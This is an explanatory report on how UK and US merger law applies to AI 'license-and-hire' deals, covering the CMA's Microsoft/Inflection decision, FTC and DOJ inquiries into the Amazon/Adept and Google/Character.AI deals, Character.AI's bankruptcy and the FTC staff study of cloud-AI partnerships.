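# Antitrust scrutiny of AI license-and-hire deals in the UK and the US, 2024–2025

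## How license-and-hire deals work and when merger law reaches them

In a license-and-hire deal, also called a "reverse acquihire", a large company hires a startup's key staff and licenses its technology, while the startup stays a separate company. These deals became prominent in 2024, when Microsoft made one with Inflection, Amazon with Adept and Google with Character.AI, each hiring the startup's leaders. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers, decided that Microsoft's deal counted as a merger and then cleared it. In the US, where the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ) share merger enforcement, press reports described inquiries into whether the companies had structured their deals to avoid merger review.

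Merger law applies to acquisitions of shares, assets or a business. A license-and-hire deal gives the buyer much of what an acquisition would, but through several separate contracts. Whether merger law applies to it depends on what each contract transfers and whether a regulator may consider the contracts together.

### The parts of the deal

The buyer first offers jobs to the startup's founders and engineers, who resign individually and sign new employment contracts. The share of employees who leave varies widely. Fridman (2026), in *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger*, counts nearly all of about seventy employees at Inflection, but only about a quarter at Covariant, a robotics startup whose founders Amazon hired in August 2024.

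Along with making job offers, the buyer takes a license to the startup's technology. The license is usually non-exclusive, so the startup may keep using the technology and license it to others, including the buyer's rivals. In *The Rise of the Pracquisition*, Hutchinson (2026) doubts that this freedom is worth much once the engineers who built the technology have left.

The startup also waives its legal claims over the hiring, and its shareholders may too. The CMA's decision *Microsoft Corporation's Hiring of Certain Former Employees of Inflection* (2024) describes the waiver as a separate agreement with its own price.

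The license fee goes to the startup, which can pass it on to investors as dividends or by buying back their shares. A buyer that mainly wants the team has no obvious reason to pay for a license. Hutchinson argues that the fee compensates investors, who might otherwise sue the founders and the board for breaching their duties to the company. Microsoft told the CMA that the license let the former Inflection staff use what they knew without risk of litigation. Both explanations could be true, and under both the license is largely protection against lawsuits, so the fee is a poor guide to what the technology is worth. Fridman points out that the parties could move money from the license to the waiver without changing much of the deal's substance.

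In an ordinary acquihire, the buyer purchases the whole company, mainly to get its engineers. *Acqui-hiring* (Coyle and Polsky, 2013) explains why engineers would go through a sale when they could just quit and take the job. Part of the explanation is social, since selling a startup carried more prestige than leaving one, and founders wanted their investors to feel fairly treated. Tax also mattered, because engineers could receive some of the price as capital gains on their shares instead of as pay.

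In an acquihire, every shareholder receives part of the price. In a license-and-hire deal, the founders and the chosen engineers negotiate their own pay, the investors get whatever the license fee yields, and the employees left behind hold shares in a company that has lost its key people. Hutchinson expects late investors, who bought in near the peak valuation, to do worst. For merger law, the important difference is that an acquihire transfers the company itself, and the buyer's motive does not change its filing duties.

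### Which deals need a US filing

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976, companies must notify the FTC and the DOJ before completing an acquisition above a set value, and then wait, normally for 30 days. If the reviewing agency issues a "second request" for information, it gets another 30 days after the parties substantially comply, as Mondaq's *FTC Announces 2026 Revised Thresholds and Filing Fees for HSR Filings* explains. The wait is meant to let the agencies act before two businesses combine, because separating them afterwards is hard.

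The minimum deal value for an HSR filing was $119.5 million in 2024 and is now $133.9 million, according to DLA Piper's *FTC announces 2026 HSR thresholds*. Between that figure and $535.5 million, a filing is due only if one party has sales or assets of at least $267.8 million and the other has at least $26.8 million. A young company with little revenue and few assets could fall short of the $26.8 million threshold. Above $535.5 million ($478 million in 2024), the size of the parties is irrelevant.

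Whatever a deal's value, it requires a filing only if the buyer ends up holding voting shares, assets or an interest in an unincorporated business. For licenses, the FTC's Premerger Notification Office, which administers the system, distinguishes between exclusive and non-exclusive ones. In an email exchange, staff of the FTC (2005) confirmed that an exclusive license is a transfer of an asset even if it is limited in duration and field of use. In the staff's view, however, no asset has changed hands if the owner keeps the right to use the technology.

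That can make a license non-exclusive even when the contract calls it exclusive. In an arrangement that counsel described to the FTC (2009), one drug company was to receive "exclusive" rights to a product while the other kept the right to manufacture it. FTC staff agreed that the license needed no filing. The FTC later changed its approach for pharmaceutical patents, and a federal appeals court upheld the new rule in 2015. Fridman notes that adopting a similar rule for AI could be harder, because the court deferred to the agency's reading of the statute under a doctrine that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024.

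Hiring people is not an acquisition of assets either, and FTC staff took this view long before the AI deals. A letter from counsel to the FTC, apparently from May 2002 judging by its file number, describes a professional services firm that planned to hire several partners from a competitor. The firm would pay the competitor a total of possibly more than $50 million to waive the partners' non-compete agreements, and would also take non-exclusive software licenses. According to the letter, the staff advised that no filing was required. Microsoft's 2024 deal closely resembled this one in form, though in a different industry.

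Under long-standing FTC staff practice, hiring a company's employees and taking a non-exclusive license ordinarily does not require an HSR filing. But the FTC publishes staff advice with a warning that it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's own position, and the statute refers simply to "assets". Fridman argues that this word is broad enough to cover a startup's know-how. When the agencies order merging companies to sell part of a business, the assets to be sold often include know-how, and one such order covered the "unwritten knowledge of employees". Fridman reasons that if one company can sell know-how, another can acquire it.

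The argument has some force, but divestiture orders are written to make the divested business viable, not to interpret the HSR Act. Fridman also concedes that no such order has defined employees themselves as assets. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, opposes requiring filings for non-exclusive licenses and ordinary hiring. It argues that the licensor remains an independent competitor and that the filing burden would discourage startups from entering the market.

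### The rule against avoidance devices

The FTC's *16 CFR § 801.90* (2010) also bars structuring a deal to avoid the filing. The agencies disregard any transaction or device used "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply" and apply the Act to the substance of the deal. In one of the rule's examples, a buyer would owe a filing if it bought a chain of twenty hardware stores all at once, so the parties sign five contracts for $12 million each and complete them on five successive days. The agencies would treat this as a single purchase.

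In March 2016 Toshiba needed to book the sale of its medical business before its financial year ended, which left too little time for a merger review. Canon paid about $6.1 billion for a single non-voting share and options on the rest, while a company created for the deal held the voting shares for a nominal sum. Canon later filed for merger review and exercised the options once it had clearance. The agencies alleged that Canon had been the real owner since March, because it alone stood to gain or lose from the business. The two companies settled for $2.5 million each in 2019, as HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) recounts.

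Such cases are rare, though the penalties have grown. In July 2026 the FTC announced a $12 million settlement over a medical-device acquisition, the largest penalty yet for failing to file, according to BCLP's *The Perils of Ignoring the HSR Act*. The FTC objected that the buyer, Edwards Lifesciences, had made up a difference over price through a separate investment in Genesis instead of raising the stated price, according to Cooley's *FTC Secures Record $12 Million Penalty for HSR Violation* (2026).

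After the Canon case, FTC staff proposed treating a deal's structure as an avoidance device if the benefit that motivated it comes from avoiding or delaying the filing, even if the parties had a respectable reason for hurrying. A structure chosen for an unrelated tax benefit would not count. The law firm HSF Kramer considers this test too simple, since parties may deliberately price a deal just under the threshold without breaking the rule.

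The avoidance rule is also harder to apply to license-and-hire deals than to the hardware and Canon examples, where the agencies find a purchase of shares once they disregard the device. If they disregard the form of a license-and-hire deal, they find a team, its know-how and permission to use some technology. They would still have to show that this amounts to an acquisition of assets, so the rule does not resolve the dispute over what "assets" means.

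### Section 7: challenging a deal that needed no filing

The HSR Act governs only who must give notice. Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. It applies to deals of any value, whether or not a filing was required. HSF Kramer notes that the agencies routinely review deals below the HSR threshold and often challenge them.

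Section 7 still requires an acquisition of stock or assets. It covered only stock when Congress passed it in 1914, and Congress added assets in 1950 to close that gap. The agencies read "assets" somewhat more broadly under Section 7 than the HSR staff do. In their 2017 licensing guidelines, which Fridman quotes, they said they would apply merger analysis to a nominally non-exclusive license if it is "exclusive in fact". A license might fit that description if the startup stops using its own technology after the deal.

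Even then, the agency would have to prove that the deal was likely to harm competition, and it would be trying to undo the deal after the staff had moved. If a court found no acquisition, the agencies would have to turn to the Sherman Act, which covers monopolization and agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

### The UK rules

Companies in the UK can complete a merger without notifying the CMA, but the CMA looks for unnotified deals and can call them in for review. It generally has four months to decide whether to open an in-depth investigation into a completed deal, counted from completion or from when the material facts became known, whichever is later.

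The CMA needs a "relevant merger situation" to have jurisdiction. First, two enterprises must cease to be distinct, which happens when they come under common ownership or control. The CMA explains in the Inflection decision that an enterprise means the activities of a business or part of them, whatever legal entity carries them on. There is no minimum size. The UK Supreme Court has distinguished an enterprise from "bare assets", which a company could get by buying equipment or recruiting staff separately in the market. The CMA looks for some economic continuity between what the target did before and what the buyer can do afterwards. Its guidance accepts that employees and their know-how can sometimes be enough on their own.

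The deal must also be significant enough in the UK. It meets this requirement if the target's UK turnover exceeds £100 million (£70 million before January 2025). It can also qualify under the share of supply test if the merged businesses supply or acquire at least 25% of some good or service in the UK and the deal adds to that share. The CMA has wide discretion over how to describe the good or service and measure the share, and its description need not match an economic market. The 2025 reform added another test for very large companies, which does not require the two businesses to overlap.

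Jurisdiction lets the CMA investigate a deal, but it is not a finding of harm. In phase 1, which lasts up to 40 working days, the CMA considers whether there is a realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition. If there is, it normally opens phase 2 unless the companies offer an adequate remedy. In phase 2, an independent group drawn from the CMA's panel conducts an in-depth inquiry, which usually lasts up to 24 weeks and can be extended by eight. The group decides whether harm is more likely than not, and it can block a merger or order the buyer to sell what it bought.

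### One price, three structures

Suppose that in 2026 a large software company pays $600 million for what it wants from a 70-person startup. Both supply chatbots in the UK, where the buyer has 30% of chatbot usage and the startup has 1%. The startup has almost no UK turnover.

If the buyer purchases all the shares, the deal requires a US filing whatever the size of the parties, because the price is above $535.5 million. The buyer must then wait before closing. In the UK, two enterprises clearly cease to be distinct. The deal fails the turnover test but meets the share of supply test, because the combined share is 31%, including an increment of 1%. The CMA could go straight to asking whether losing the startup as a competitor matters.

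Suppose the buyer takes only an exclusive license and the team stays at the startup. A US filing is due if the startup gives up its own right to use the technology. If the startup can keep running its chatbot on that technology, the license is probably not exclusive for HSR purposes and no filing is needed. The CMA would ask whether the buyer has obtained part of a working business or only an asset. Without the engineers, continuity might be hard to show, unless the buyer also got something like the product's existing users. The startup's 1% would count only if the activity behind it had moved to the buyer.

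Finally, suppose the buyer takes a non-exclusive license and hires 65 of the 70 employees. Ordinarily no US filing is due, although the price is the same and the startup has lost nearly everyone who could compete with the buyer. The FTC or the DOJ could still investigate under Section 7. The CMA may have a stronger case for jurisdiction here than over the exclusive license, because it would ask whether the team, its know-how and the license together let the buyer continue what the startup had been doing. If the 65 hires resume work on much the same chatbot, the answer is probably yes, and the CMA can count the startup's 1% towards the share of supply. If the buyer had hired only five of them for an unrelated project, the deal would look much more like ordinary recruitment.

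## The UK decision on Microsoft and Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022. The company built its own foundation models (large AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks) and used them to run Pi, a free chatbot intended as a companion. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman as chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan as the division's chief scientist. Almost all of their colleagues at Inflection also moved to Microsoft.

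### The terms of the deal

According to the CMA, four agreements accompanied the job offers. Microsoft took a non-exclusive license to Inflection's intellectual property as it existed on the date of the agreement. Inflection and its shareholders waived any claims over the hiring. Microsoft raised the limit on the line of credit it already provided to Inflection and removed restrictions on how Inflection could use the money. Under a transition services agreement, some of Microsoft's new hires would temporarily continue giving Inflection engineering and technical support. Microsoft also gained access to computing clusters. The CMA redacted all the prices, but press reports put the total at about $650 million.

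Microsoft told the CMA that buying Inflection outright would have brought no material synergies. It said it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and did not want a second one, Pi's users or another trademark. The CMA thought Microsoft's internal documents supported this explanation "to an extent", but it found signs of other motives, which it also redacted.

The CMA's own staff picked out the deal for investigation. They invited comments from 24 April 2024 and opened the formal phase 1 inquiry on 16 July, according to the CMA's case page, *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024). The CMA stopped the statutory clock for about a month in May and June because the parties failed to comply with its demands for information. It cleared the deal on 4 September and published the full decision on 24 October.

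### Whether Microsoft acquired an enterprise

The CMA could review the deal only if Microsoft had acquired an enterprise and not just "bare assets". To decide which it was, the CMA relied on a 2015 Supreme Court judgment about the assets of SeaFrance, a cross-Channel ferry operator that had gone into liquidation. In applying the judgment, the CMA first considers whether the buyer got more than it could have by acquiring the same assets separately on the open market. If so, it considers whether the buyer got that extra benefit because the assets had already worked together in the target's business. For example, seventy engineers who have spent two years building the same product may be worth more to a buyer than seventy hired from different employers.

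Microsoft argued that it had only recruited individuals. It said that each employee had chosen to resign and accept a separate offer, that no offer depended on anyone else's acceptance, and that it had set no minimum number of acceptances. It added that some people had stayed at Inflection or gone elsewhere, and that the staff it hired had not moved under the UK's TUPE rules, which transfer employment contracts automatically when a business changes hands.

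Microsoft also denied that Inflection's business had continued at Microsoft. It described Inflection as an "AI studio" whose consumer chatbot, Pi, proved the technology and whose sales to companies would pay for it, making the two inseparable. It argued that this business model had not moved to Microsoft, since the new employees worked on Copilot, while Inflection kept Pi and all its intellectual property and could license them to anyone.

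The CMA reasoned that AI technology dates quickly, so intellectual property soon loses its value unless a capable team keeps developing the product. It therefore considered the people who develop a foundation model or chatbot to be the core of the business. Microsoft had acquired such a team and its collective know-how, which the CMA wrote "would be sufficient in itself" to count as acquiring an enterprise. The license reinforced this conclusion, and the computing clusters were not necessary for it.

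On this reasoning, a buyer cannot avoid UK review simply by leaving out the license. This is probably the most far-reaching part of the decision, but the CMA was less firm a few paragraphs earlier, where it wrote only that collective know-how "may be sufficient". Because Microsoft did take a license, the CMA never had to rely on the stronger claim alone, and Microsoft had little reason to challenge it in court after winning clearance.

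To establish continuity, the CMA did not need to show that Inflection's whole business had moved, because part of a business's activities can be an enterprise. This greatly weakened the "AI studio" argument. The CMA compared the team's work before and after the move, using Microsoft's board papers, a transcript of Suleyman's talk to Inflection's staff on the day of the announcement, and project documents from both companies. It found that the team had continued at least its consumer work inside Microsoft, now for Copilot. Microsoft had gained a group that had established projects, priorities and ways of working and could start at once. The CMA thought Microsoft would not have had this benefit if it had assembled the same assets from several sources.

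The CMA redacts nearly everything it quotes from those documents, so outsiders can follow its argument but cannot check how closely the new work resembled the old, and the argument depends heavily on that resemblance. A team that moves to a competitor usually keeps doing similar work, and if that were enough, hiring almost any intact team could count as a merger. The CMA does not specify the number of employees, or share of a workforce, at which recruitment becomes an acquisition.

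The CMA's case is stronger on the order of the steps. The waiver was a condition of the job offers, which Microsoft then made to all of Inflection's employees. In a letter of intent dated 1 March 2024, the two companies had also committed to measures to retain the team. A company that merely recruits from a competitor does not normally pay the competitor and its shareholders first. The CMA accepted that the offers did not depend on each other, but considered this consistent with the intense competition for AI staff, in which Microsoft would want each person even if others refused. It also did not matter that the old contracts had ended and new ones had begun, because in economic terms the core team had still moved.

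The CMA made its finding on jurisdiction at phase 1, where it needed to believe only that it "is or may be the case" that a relevant merger situation existed.

### The share of supply

Inflection's turnover did not meet the UK threshold, so the CMA had to use the 25% share of supply test. Microsoft objected that the people it had hired added nothing to its share, because they did not own or offer a chatbot and Pi's users had stayed with Inflection. The CMA instead credited the team with the share Pi had held just before the deal, which it considered the best sign of the strength of the business that had moved. This follows naturally if an enterprise moved to Microsoft, which had to be true anyway for the CMA to have jurisdiction.

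The CMA based its share figures on estimates from the web traffic firm SimilarWeb of UK visits to fourteen chatbot websites. Microsoft had selected the fourteen chatbots when the CMA asked it for data. In February 2024, ChatGPT had 60–70% of the visits, while Copilot and Pi had 0–5% each. The CMA added the three together to get a combined share of 60–70%.

Microsoft complained that the figures left out mobile apps and chatbots inside other software, and the CMA agreed that the data had limitations. But missing chatbots alone could hardly have changed the result, because they would have needed 1.4 to 1.8 times as many visits as all fourteen listed chatbots together to bring a share of 60–70% down to 25%.

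The choice of whose chatbots to count mattered far more. Copilot and Pi together had at most 10%, so on this measure the deal met the 25% test only because the CMA counted OpenAI's ChatGPT as Microsoft's. It reasoned that Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI had given Microsoft "material influence" over OpenAI's policy, the lowest level of control that UK merger law recognises. The CMA might have found another measure that Microsoft met without OpenAI, but it did not propose one.

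When the CMA decided the Inflection case, it was still investigating Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and said it had reached no view on whether it could review the partnership. In March 2025 it concluded that it could not (*Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc*, 2025). The law firm Macfarlanes explains in *Open and shut* that a company with some control over another creates a new merger situation only if it moves up to a higher level of control. Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, and it was too late to review how it gained that influence. The CMA did not believe that Microsoft had since gained the power to determine OpenAI's policy. For example, OpenAI had found new investors, and Microsoft had given up part of its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing.

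That outcome supports the CMA's decision to count ChatGPT in the Inflection case, because the count required only material influence. Microsoft had acknowledged such influence in a submission of May 2024, four months before the Inflection decision, although OpenAI at first denied it. The CMA took the 2019 date largely as a starting point, but it also gathered evidence of Microsoft's influence in 2023 and 2024, the relevant period for a count of visits in February 2024, and described that influence as high. Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI was too old to review, but it gave the CMA jurisdiction over the later and much smaller Inflection deal.

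The OpenAI investigation also covered the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft announced that it had hired him and offered a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted one. A large majority of the staff threatened to accept, but Altman returned to OpenAI within days and the staff stayed. The CMA examined the episode only as evidence of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. Under the CMA's reasoning about Inflection, hiring that many people could have counted as acquiring an enterprise, even without a license.

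### Why the CMA cleared the deal

The CMA then considered whether the deal created a realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition. Its baseline was competition as it stood just before the deal, since nobody had proposed a different one. It examined two theories of harm, one that the deal might remove Inflection as a competitor in consumer chatbots and the other that it might do so in foundation models.

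The deal could not have reduced competition between chatbots by much. Inflection's Pi ranked tenth of the fourteen chatbots by UK visits and was far smaller than the ninth. Its share stayed broadly flat between January and April 2024, while many competitors' visits grew materially. Few of Microsoft's internal documents mentioned Inflection, though Microsoft regularly tracked other competitors.

Inflection believed it led in what it called emotional intelligence (EQ), which made Pi's conversation warmer and more attentive. No objective measure of EQ exists, and most of the competitors the CMA consulted had no view on how good Pi's was. Several said other chatbots had it too. The CMA concluded that competitors could readily copy Pi's features if users came to value them.

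The CMA also considered whether Inflection could have grown into a stronger competitor. Its guidelines allow it to find harm to innovation without proving that a new product would have succeeded. It decided this growth was unlikely, because Inflection had no strong capacity for innovation compared with its competitors and would have struggled to win users from them. Outsiders can assess this conclusion less easily than the figures on visits, because the CMA redacts much of the evidence about Inflection's plans and difficulties, and the outside companies it consulted offered no evidence on whether Pi could have improved.

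The theory about foundation models concerned Inflection's early-stage plan to supply its models to businesses. These were largely the same models that ran Pi. One potential customer had considered testing them but said that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could offer comparable qualities. Another saw nothing that made Inflection stand out. The CMA found no sign in Microsoft's documents that the company was responding to Inflection's plans, even though Inflection had already advertised a waiting list on its website.

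Evidence from several sources shows fairly convincingly that Inflection was a weak competitor, but most of it concerns Inflection's products, whereas the CMA had based its jurisdiction on the team. Two competitors named the engineers and managers as Inflection's main strengths, and the CMA accepted that they gave Inflection an advantage. These findings are consistent, since a team can be valuable to a new employer without having been much of a threat to it. But the focus on products means that the CMA assessed the loss of Pi as a competitor more closely than what Microsoft gained by hiring the people behind it.

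Neither theory dealt with the concentration of talent or computing power. The CMA called expertise an important input for which developers compete hard, and computing power one of their largest costs. But it did not examine whether Microsoft, which also sells cloud computing, would make it harder for other developers to compete by hiring another experienced team. That would have been difficult to show from the hiring of one small team. In the OpenAI case, the CMA raised related concerns, including that Microsoft might restrict competitors' access to OpenAI's models. It never decided whether those concerns were justified, because it had no jurisdiction.

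Phase 1 sets a low bar for further investigation, so the clearance means the CMA did not see even a realistic prospect of harm under the two theories it examined. It made no finding on any other kind of harm.

### Inflection after the deal

Inflection appointed a new chief executive, Sean White, on the day of the announcement and shifted its focus to business customers. It planned to offer its latest model, Inflection 2.5, to other companies through licenses and online access, including on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. On 26 August 2024 it announced a cap on messages for free users of Pi, to reduce strain on its computing resources, and said users would be able to export their data.

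Microsoft wrote to the CMA four days later and presented the announcement as further evidence that Inflection controlled Pi's future. Inflection did still decide what happened to Pi, but it was limiting access to the product while it built up its business offering. Pi's formal independence is therefore weak evidence that it would remain a serious competitor.

### Changes to the UK rules since the decision

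If the same deal came before the CMA now, the CMA might not need to count ChatGPT. The jurisdiction test added in January 2025 applies to buyers with UK turnover above £350 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *UK Government Consults on Significant Legislative Changes to Merger Control Regime* (2026). The buyer must also have at least a 33% share of some good or service in the UK, a condition the law firm Slaughter and May described when the government was planning the test. The two businesses need not overlap, so the share could come from a product other than chatbots. The CMA has described Microsoft's positions in productivity software and desktop operating systems as strong, and one of these might meet the 33% condition. The CMA would still have to show that an enterprise had changed hands.

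Another proposed change would narrow the CMA's discretion. The CMA can currently measure the share of supply by value, cost, price, quantity, capacity, number of workers or "some other criterion, of whatever nature". In January 2026 the government proposed deleting that last option, according to Latham & Watkins. Web visits are not among the remaining criteria. The CMA could argue that visits to a free chatbot measure quantity, but Microsoft would have more grounds to object than it did in 2024. The number of workers would remain a criterion, and the CMA might find it useful when the buyer mainly acquires staff.

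The government also wants to define material influence in statute, according to Solicitors Journal's *Merger reform signals procedural shift, not enforcement retreat*. The definition could matter as much as the list of measures, because the CMA counted ChatGPT only because of that influence. Macfarlanes, in *Refining The UK Competition Regime* (2026), expects that the CMA could still have opened its inquiries into AI partnerships under the proposed rules. The CMA supports most of the package.

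On 13 May 2026 the government announced a Competition Reform Bill, which would also give the CMA's board a role in deciding in-depth merger cases (Menon 2026, *Overhaul of UK CMA's panel system outlined in Competition Reform Bill*). The government had not yet published its formal response to the consultation, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead*.

The CMA intervened in fewer mergers in 2025 and shifted its attention from global deals towards those centred on the UK, according to Solicitors Journal. It made these changes without waiting for legislation. For a deal between two American companies, the shift could matter more than the wording of the thresholds, because the CMA does not have to call in every merger it has the power to review.

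## The US inquiries and the FTC staff report

The CMA published its reasoning on the Inflection deal, but US merger investigations are normally confidential. Almost all public information about the US inquiries into the Microsoft, Amazon and Google deals comes from unnamed people who spoke to journalists. The FTC published a staff report on AI partnerships in January 2025, based on a separate study of investments in OpenAI and Anthropic.

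### Microsoft and Inflection

On 6 June 2024, eleven weeks after Microsoft announced its deal with Inflection, the Wall Street Journal reported that the FTC was investigating the deal. The newspaper relied on one unnamed person and on documents it had obtained, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft's Not-Acquisition of Inflection Draws Antitrust Concerns*. The FTC had subpoenaed both companies for documents from the previous two years, a period covering nearly all of Inflection's existence.

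The Journal reported that the FTC wanted to know whether Microsoft had designed the deal to gain control of Inflection without an FTC review. According to the Reuters article *Exclusive-FTC seeking details on Amazon deal with AI startup Adept, source says*, a source had described the inquiry to Reuters in similar terms that month. The two outlets may have spoken to the same person.

Ted Shelton, an Inflection executive, told the Journal that "Microsoft has no investment in our company." That would answer a charge that Microsoft had secretly bought shares, but it does not settle whether Microsoft acquired assets.

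The FTC was handling the matter under a division of work with the DOJ, which the New York Times reported the same week, also citing unnamed sources. The FTC would look into Microsoft and OpenAI, and the DOJ would look into the chipmaker Nvidia.

In late 2024 the FTC began a much wider investigation of Microsoft, covering its AI operations, data centers and software licensing. FTC staff were still working on it in March 2025 under a new chair, Andrew Ferguson, according to *Trump's FTC moves ahead with broad Microsoft antitrust probe* (Nylen, Sisco and Bass, 2025). The article also reported that the FTC had been examining whether Microsoft structured its OpenAI investment as a partnership to avoid a merger investigation. It did not mention Inflection, so it is not evidence that the earlier inquiry continued.

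### Amazon and Adept

David Luan co-founded Adept in 2022 to train language models that could carry out general tasks for businesses. The company raised more than $400 million, and investors at one point valued it at over $1 billion. It released some open-source models but no successful commercial product, according to Reuters.

In June 2024 Amazon hired Luan, four other Adept co-founders and an unspecified number of their colleagues. It also planned to license Adept's technology for agents, which are AI tools that perform tasks on their own, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon's AI Hiring of Adept Executives Is Under US FTC Scrutiny* (2024). Luan took charge of a new Amazon team made up largely of former Adept employees. Reuters could not establish the license fee or whether Amazon had compensated Adept's investors. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the deal was large enough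 for an HSR filing.

In July 2024 Reuters reported, citing one source, that the FTC had asked Amazon for more details of its deal with Adept. Bloomberg's own sources later described the inquiry as informal and at an early stage. Amazon, Adept and the FTC declined to comment.

Neither outlet reported that the FTC had asked whether Amazon structured this deal to avoid a filing. Reuters linked the request to the FTC's growing concern about how companies were structuring AI deals. The FTC probably had avoidance in mind, given the questions about Inflection the month before, but the public evidence for that is weaker than for the Microsoft and Google deals.

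Adept announced that it would focus on agents for specific corporate tasks instead of more general-purpose tools. It therefore planned to stay in the field where Amazon was licensing Adept's technology and had just hired its founders.

### Google and Character.AI

Character.AI offers chatbots that imitate real people and fictional characters. Its founders had left Google to start the company, and in August 2024 they returned with some of their research team. Google also took a non-exclusive license to the startup's language models.

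Under the deal, investors were to sell their shares at a price that valued the company at $2.5 billion (Sisco, 2025, *Google faces antitrust investigation over deal for AI-fueled chatbots*), up from the $1 billion at which investors had valued it in 2023 (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*). Even those who bought in at the 2023 price would have received roughly two and a half times their money, a better result than Hutchinson expects for late investors in such deals.

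If Google had bought those shares, it would ordinarily have had to make an HSR filing. Google says it has no ownership stake in Character.AI. That would be consistent with the startup buying back its own shares with money from Google, but Sisco does not say who bought them.

Citing several unnamed people, Sisco reported on 22 May 2025 that the DOJ had recently told Google it was examining whether the company had structured the agreement to avoid formal merger review. The report described an early-stage civil investigation that might not lead to enforcement action. The DOJ could also review the deal's effect on competition under Section 7.

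The DOJ declined to comment, and Character.AI did not respond. A Google spokesperson said the company was "always happy to answer any questions from regulators" and that Character.AI remained a separate company. Like Shelton's reply about Inflection, the statement addresses ownership but not what Google obtained through the hiring and the license.

In its case over Google's search monopoly, the DOJ had already asked the judge to let enforcers examine any AI-related acquisition by the company, including those below the filing thresholds. Such an order might not have settled whether a license-and-hire deal counts as an acquisition.

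It is unclear whether any of the three inquiries is still open. As of December 2026, no lawsuit or settlement over the deals, or closure of an inquiry, is publicly known. The agencies can close an investigation without announcing it, so they may have lost interest, may have found no violation or may still be working. They have no equivalent of the CMA's four-month limit for completed deals, so they could still bring a case.

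### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and began looking for a buyer. It blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Several families had sued, claiming that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its chatbots, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company settled several of the lawsuits in early 2026.

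Its chief executive, Colin Adams, told the court that it had always "struggled with profitability". It spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, while its total revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8–9 million a month. Bot Mutiny took these figures from the news site 404 Media, which had read Adams's declaration.

None of this shows that the Google deal caused the bankruptcy. Computing costs alone were far above revenue, and the company also faced lawsuits and pressure from regulators. But Adams told the court that many employees had left because they doubted the company's long-term viability. He also said the company had saved money by adapting open-weight models, which anyone can download, instead of developing its own foundation models. By the time it filed, Character.AI had therefore stopped competing with Google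 in building foundation models. We can't tell from these figures whether it would have continued if its founders had stayed.

In December 2026 a newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, won the auction for Character.AI's consumer platform with a bid of over $32 million. Disney was to pay $20 million for assets including a non-exclusive license to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Both sales still needed court approval, and a hearing was scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

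Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the investment firm Octave Advisors backs the winning bidder. Forty-two state attorneys general had tried to block a sale over concerns about the privacy of children's conversations. Character.AI says the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

### The FTC's study of AI partnerships

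The FTC began its study on 25 January 2024, almost two months before the Inflection deal. It ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to supply information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The orders relied on section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency study a market without a specific law enforcement purpose. The FTC may still use what it learns to open an investigation or help an existing one, as Nylen (2024) explained in *FTC sends subpoenas to Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon amid antitrust concerns*.

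Large technology companies had already faced criticism for avoiding merger review through these investments. Microsoft had not notified the FTC of its OpenAI investment because the investment did not amount to control under US law. Amazon and Google had invested in Anthropic through convertible notes, a form of debt that needs no notification until it converts into shares. On the day the study began, FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter criticized the companies for structuring their deals to avoid notifying the agencies.

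The companies supplied information until September 2024. FTC staff published their findings on 17 January 2025 in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, with many of the companies' confidential details redacted.

### Equity, control and spending

According to public figures the FTC staff collected, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares. Microsoft had a right to part of OpenAI's profits, reportedly up to $92 billion. The partnerships also gave the cloud companies certain rights to a share of the developers' revenue. Internal documents showed that at least some of the companies thought a full acquisition was possible.

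The cloud companies' influence over the developers varied. In at least one partnership, the cloud company's executives could consult with or advise the developer, and at least one cloud company received advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024. Reid Hoffman, who co-founded Inflection, had sat on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI at the same time for more than three years.

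Some agreements gave the cloud company exclusive or preferential treatment. OpenAI had named Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider. At least one developer had to offer models on its partner's cloud that were as good as those it sold directly, so it could not release a new model through its own service first. Several partnerships also restricted the benefits a developer could share with other cloud companies.

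The developers had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services, which the staff called "circular spending". Anthropic had reportedly committed to spending at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google. On these figures, it had committed more to Google than Google had invested in it. One cloud company wrote internally that it risked little by building computing capacity for its partner, because it could use or resell the capacity if the partner ran out of money.

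### Shared technology and know-how

The partnerships most closely resembled license-and-hire deals in how technology and know-how moved between companies. Several gave the cloud company access to core technology, with rights to test it or sell products based on it. One cloud company described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models became competitive, and at least one planned to train its models on its partner's output.

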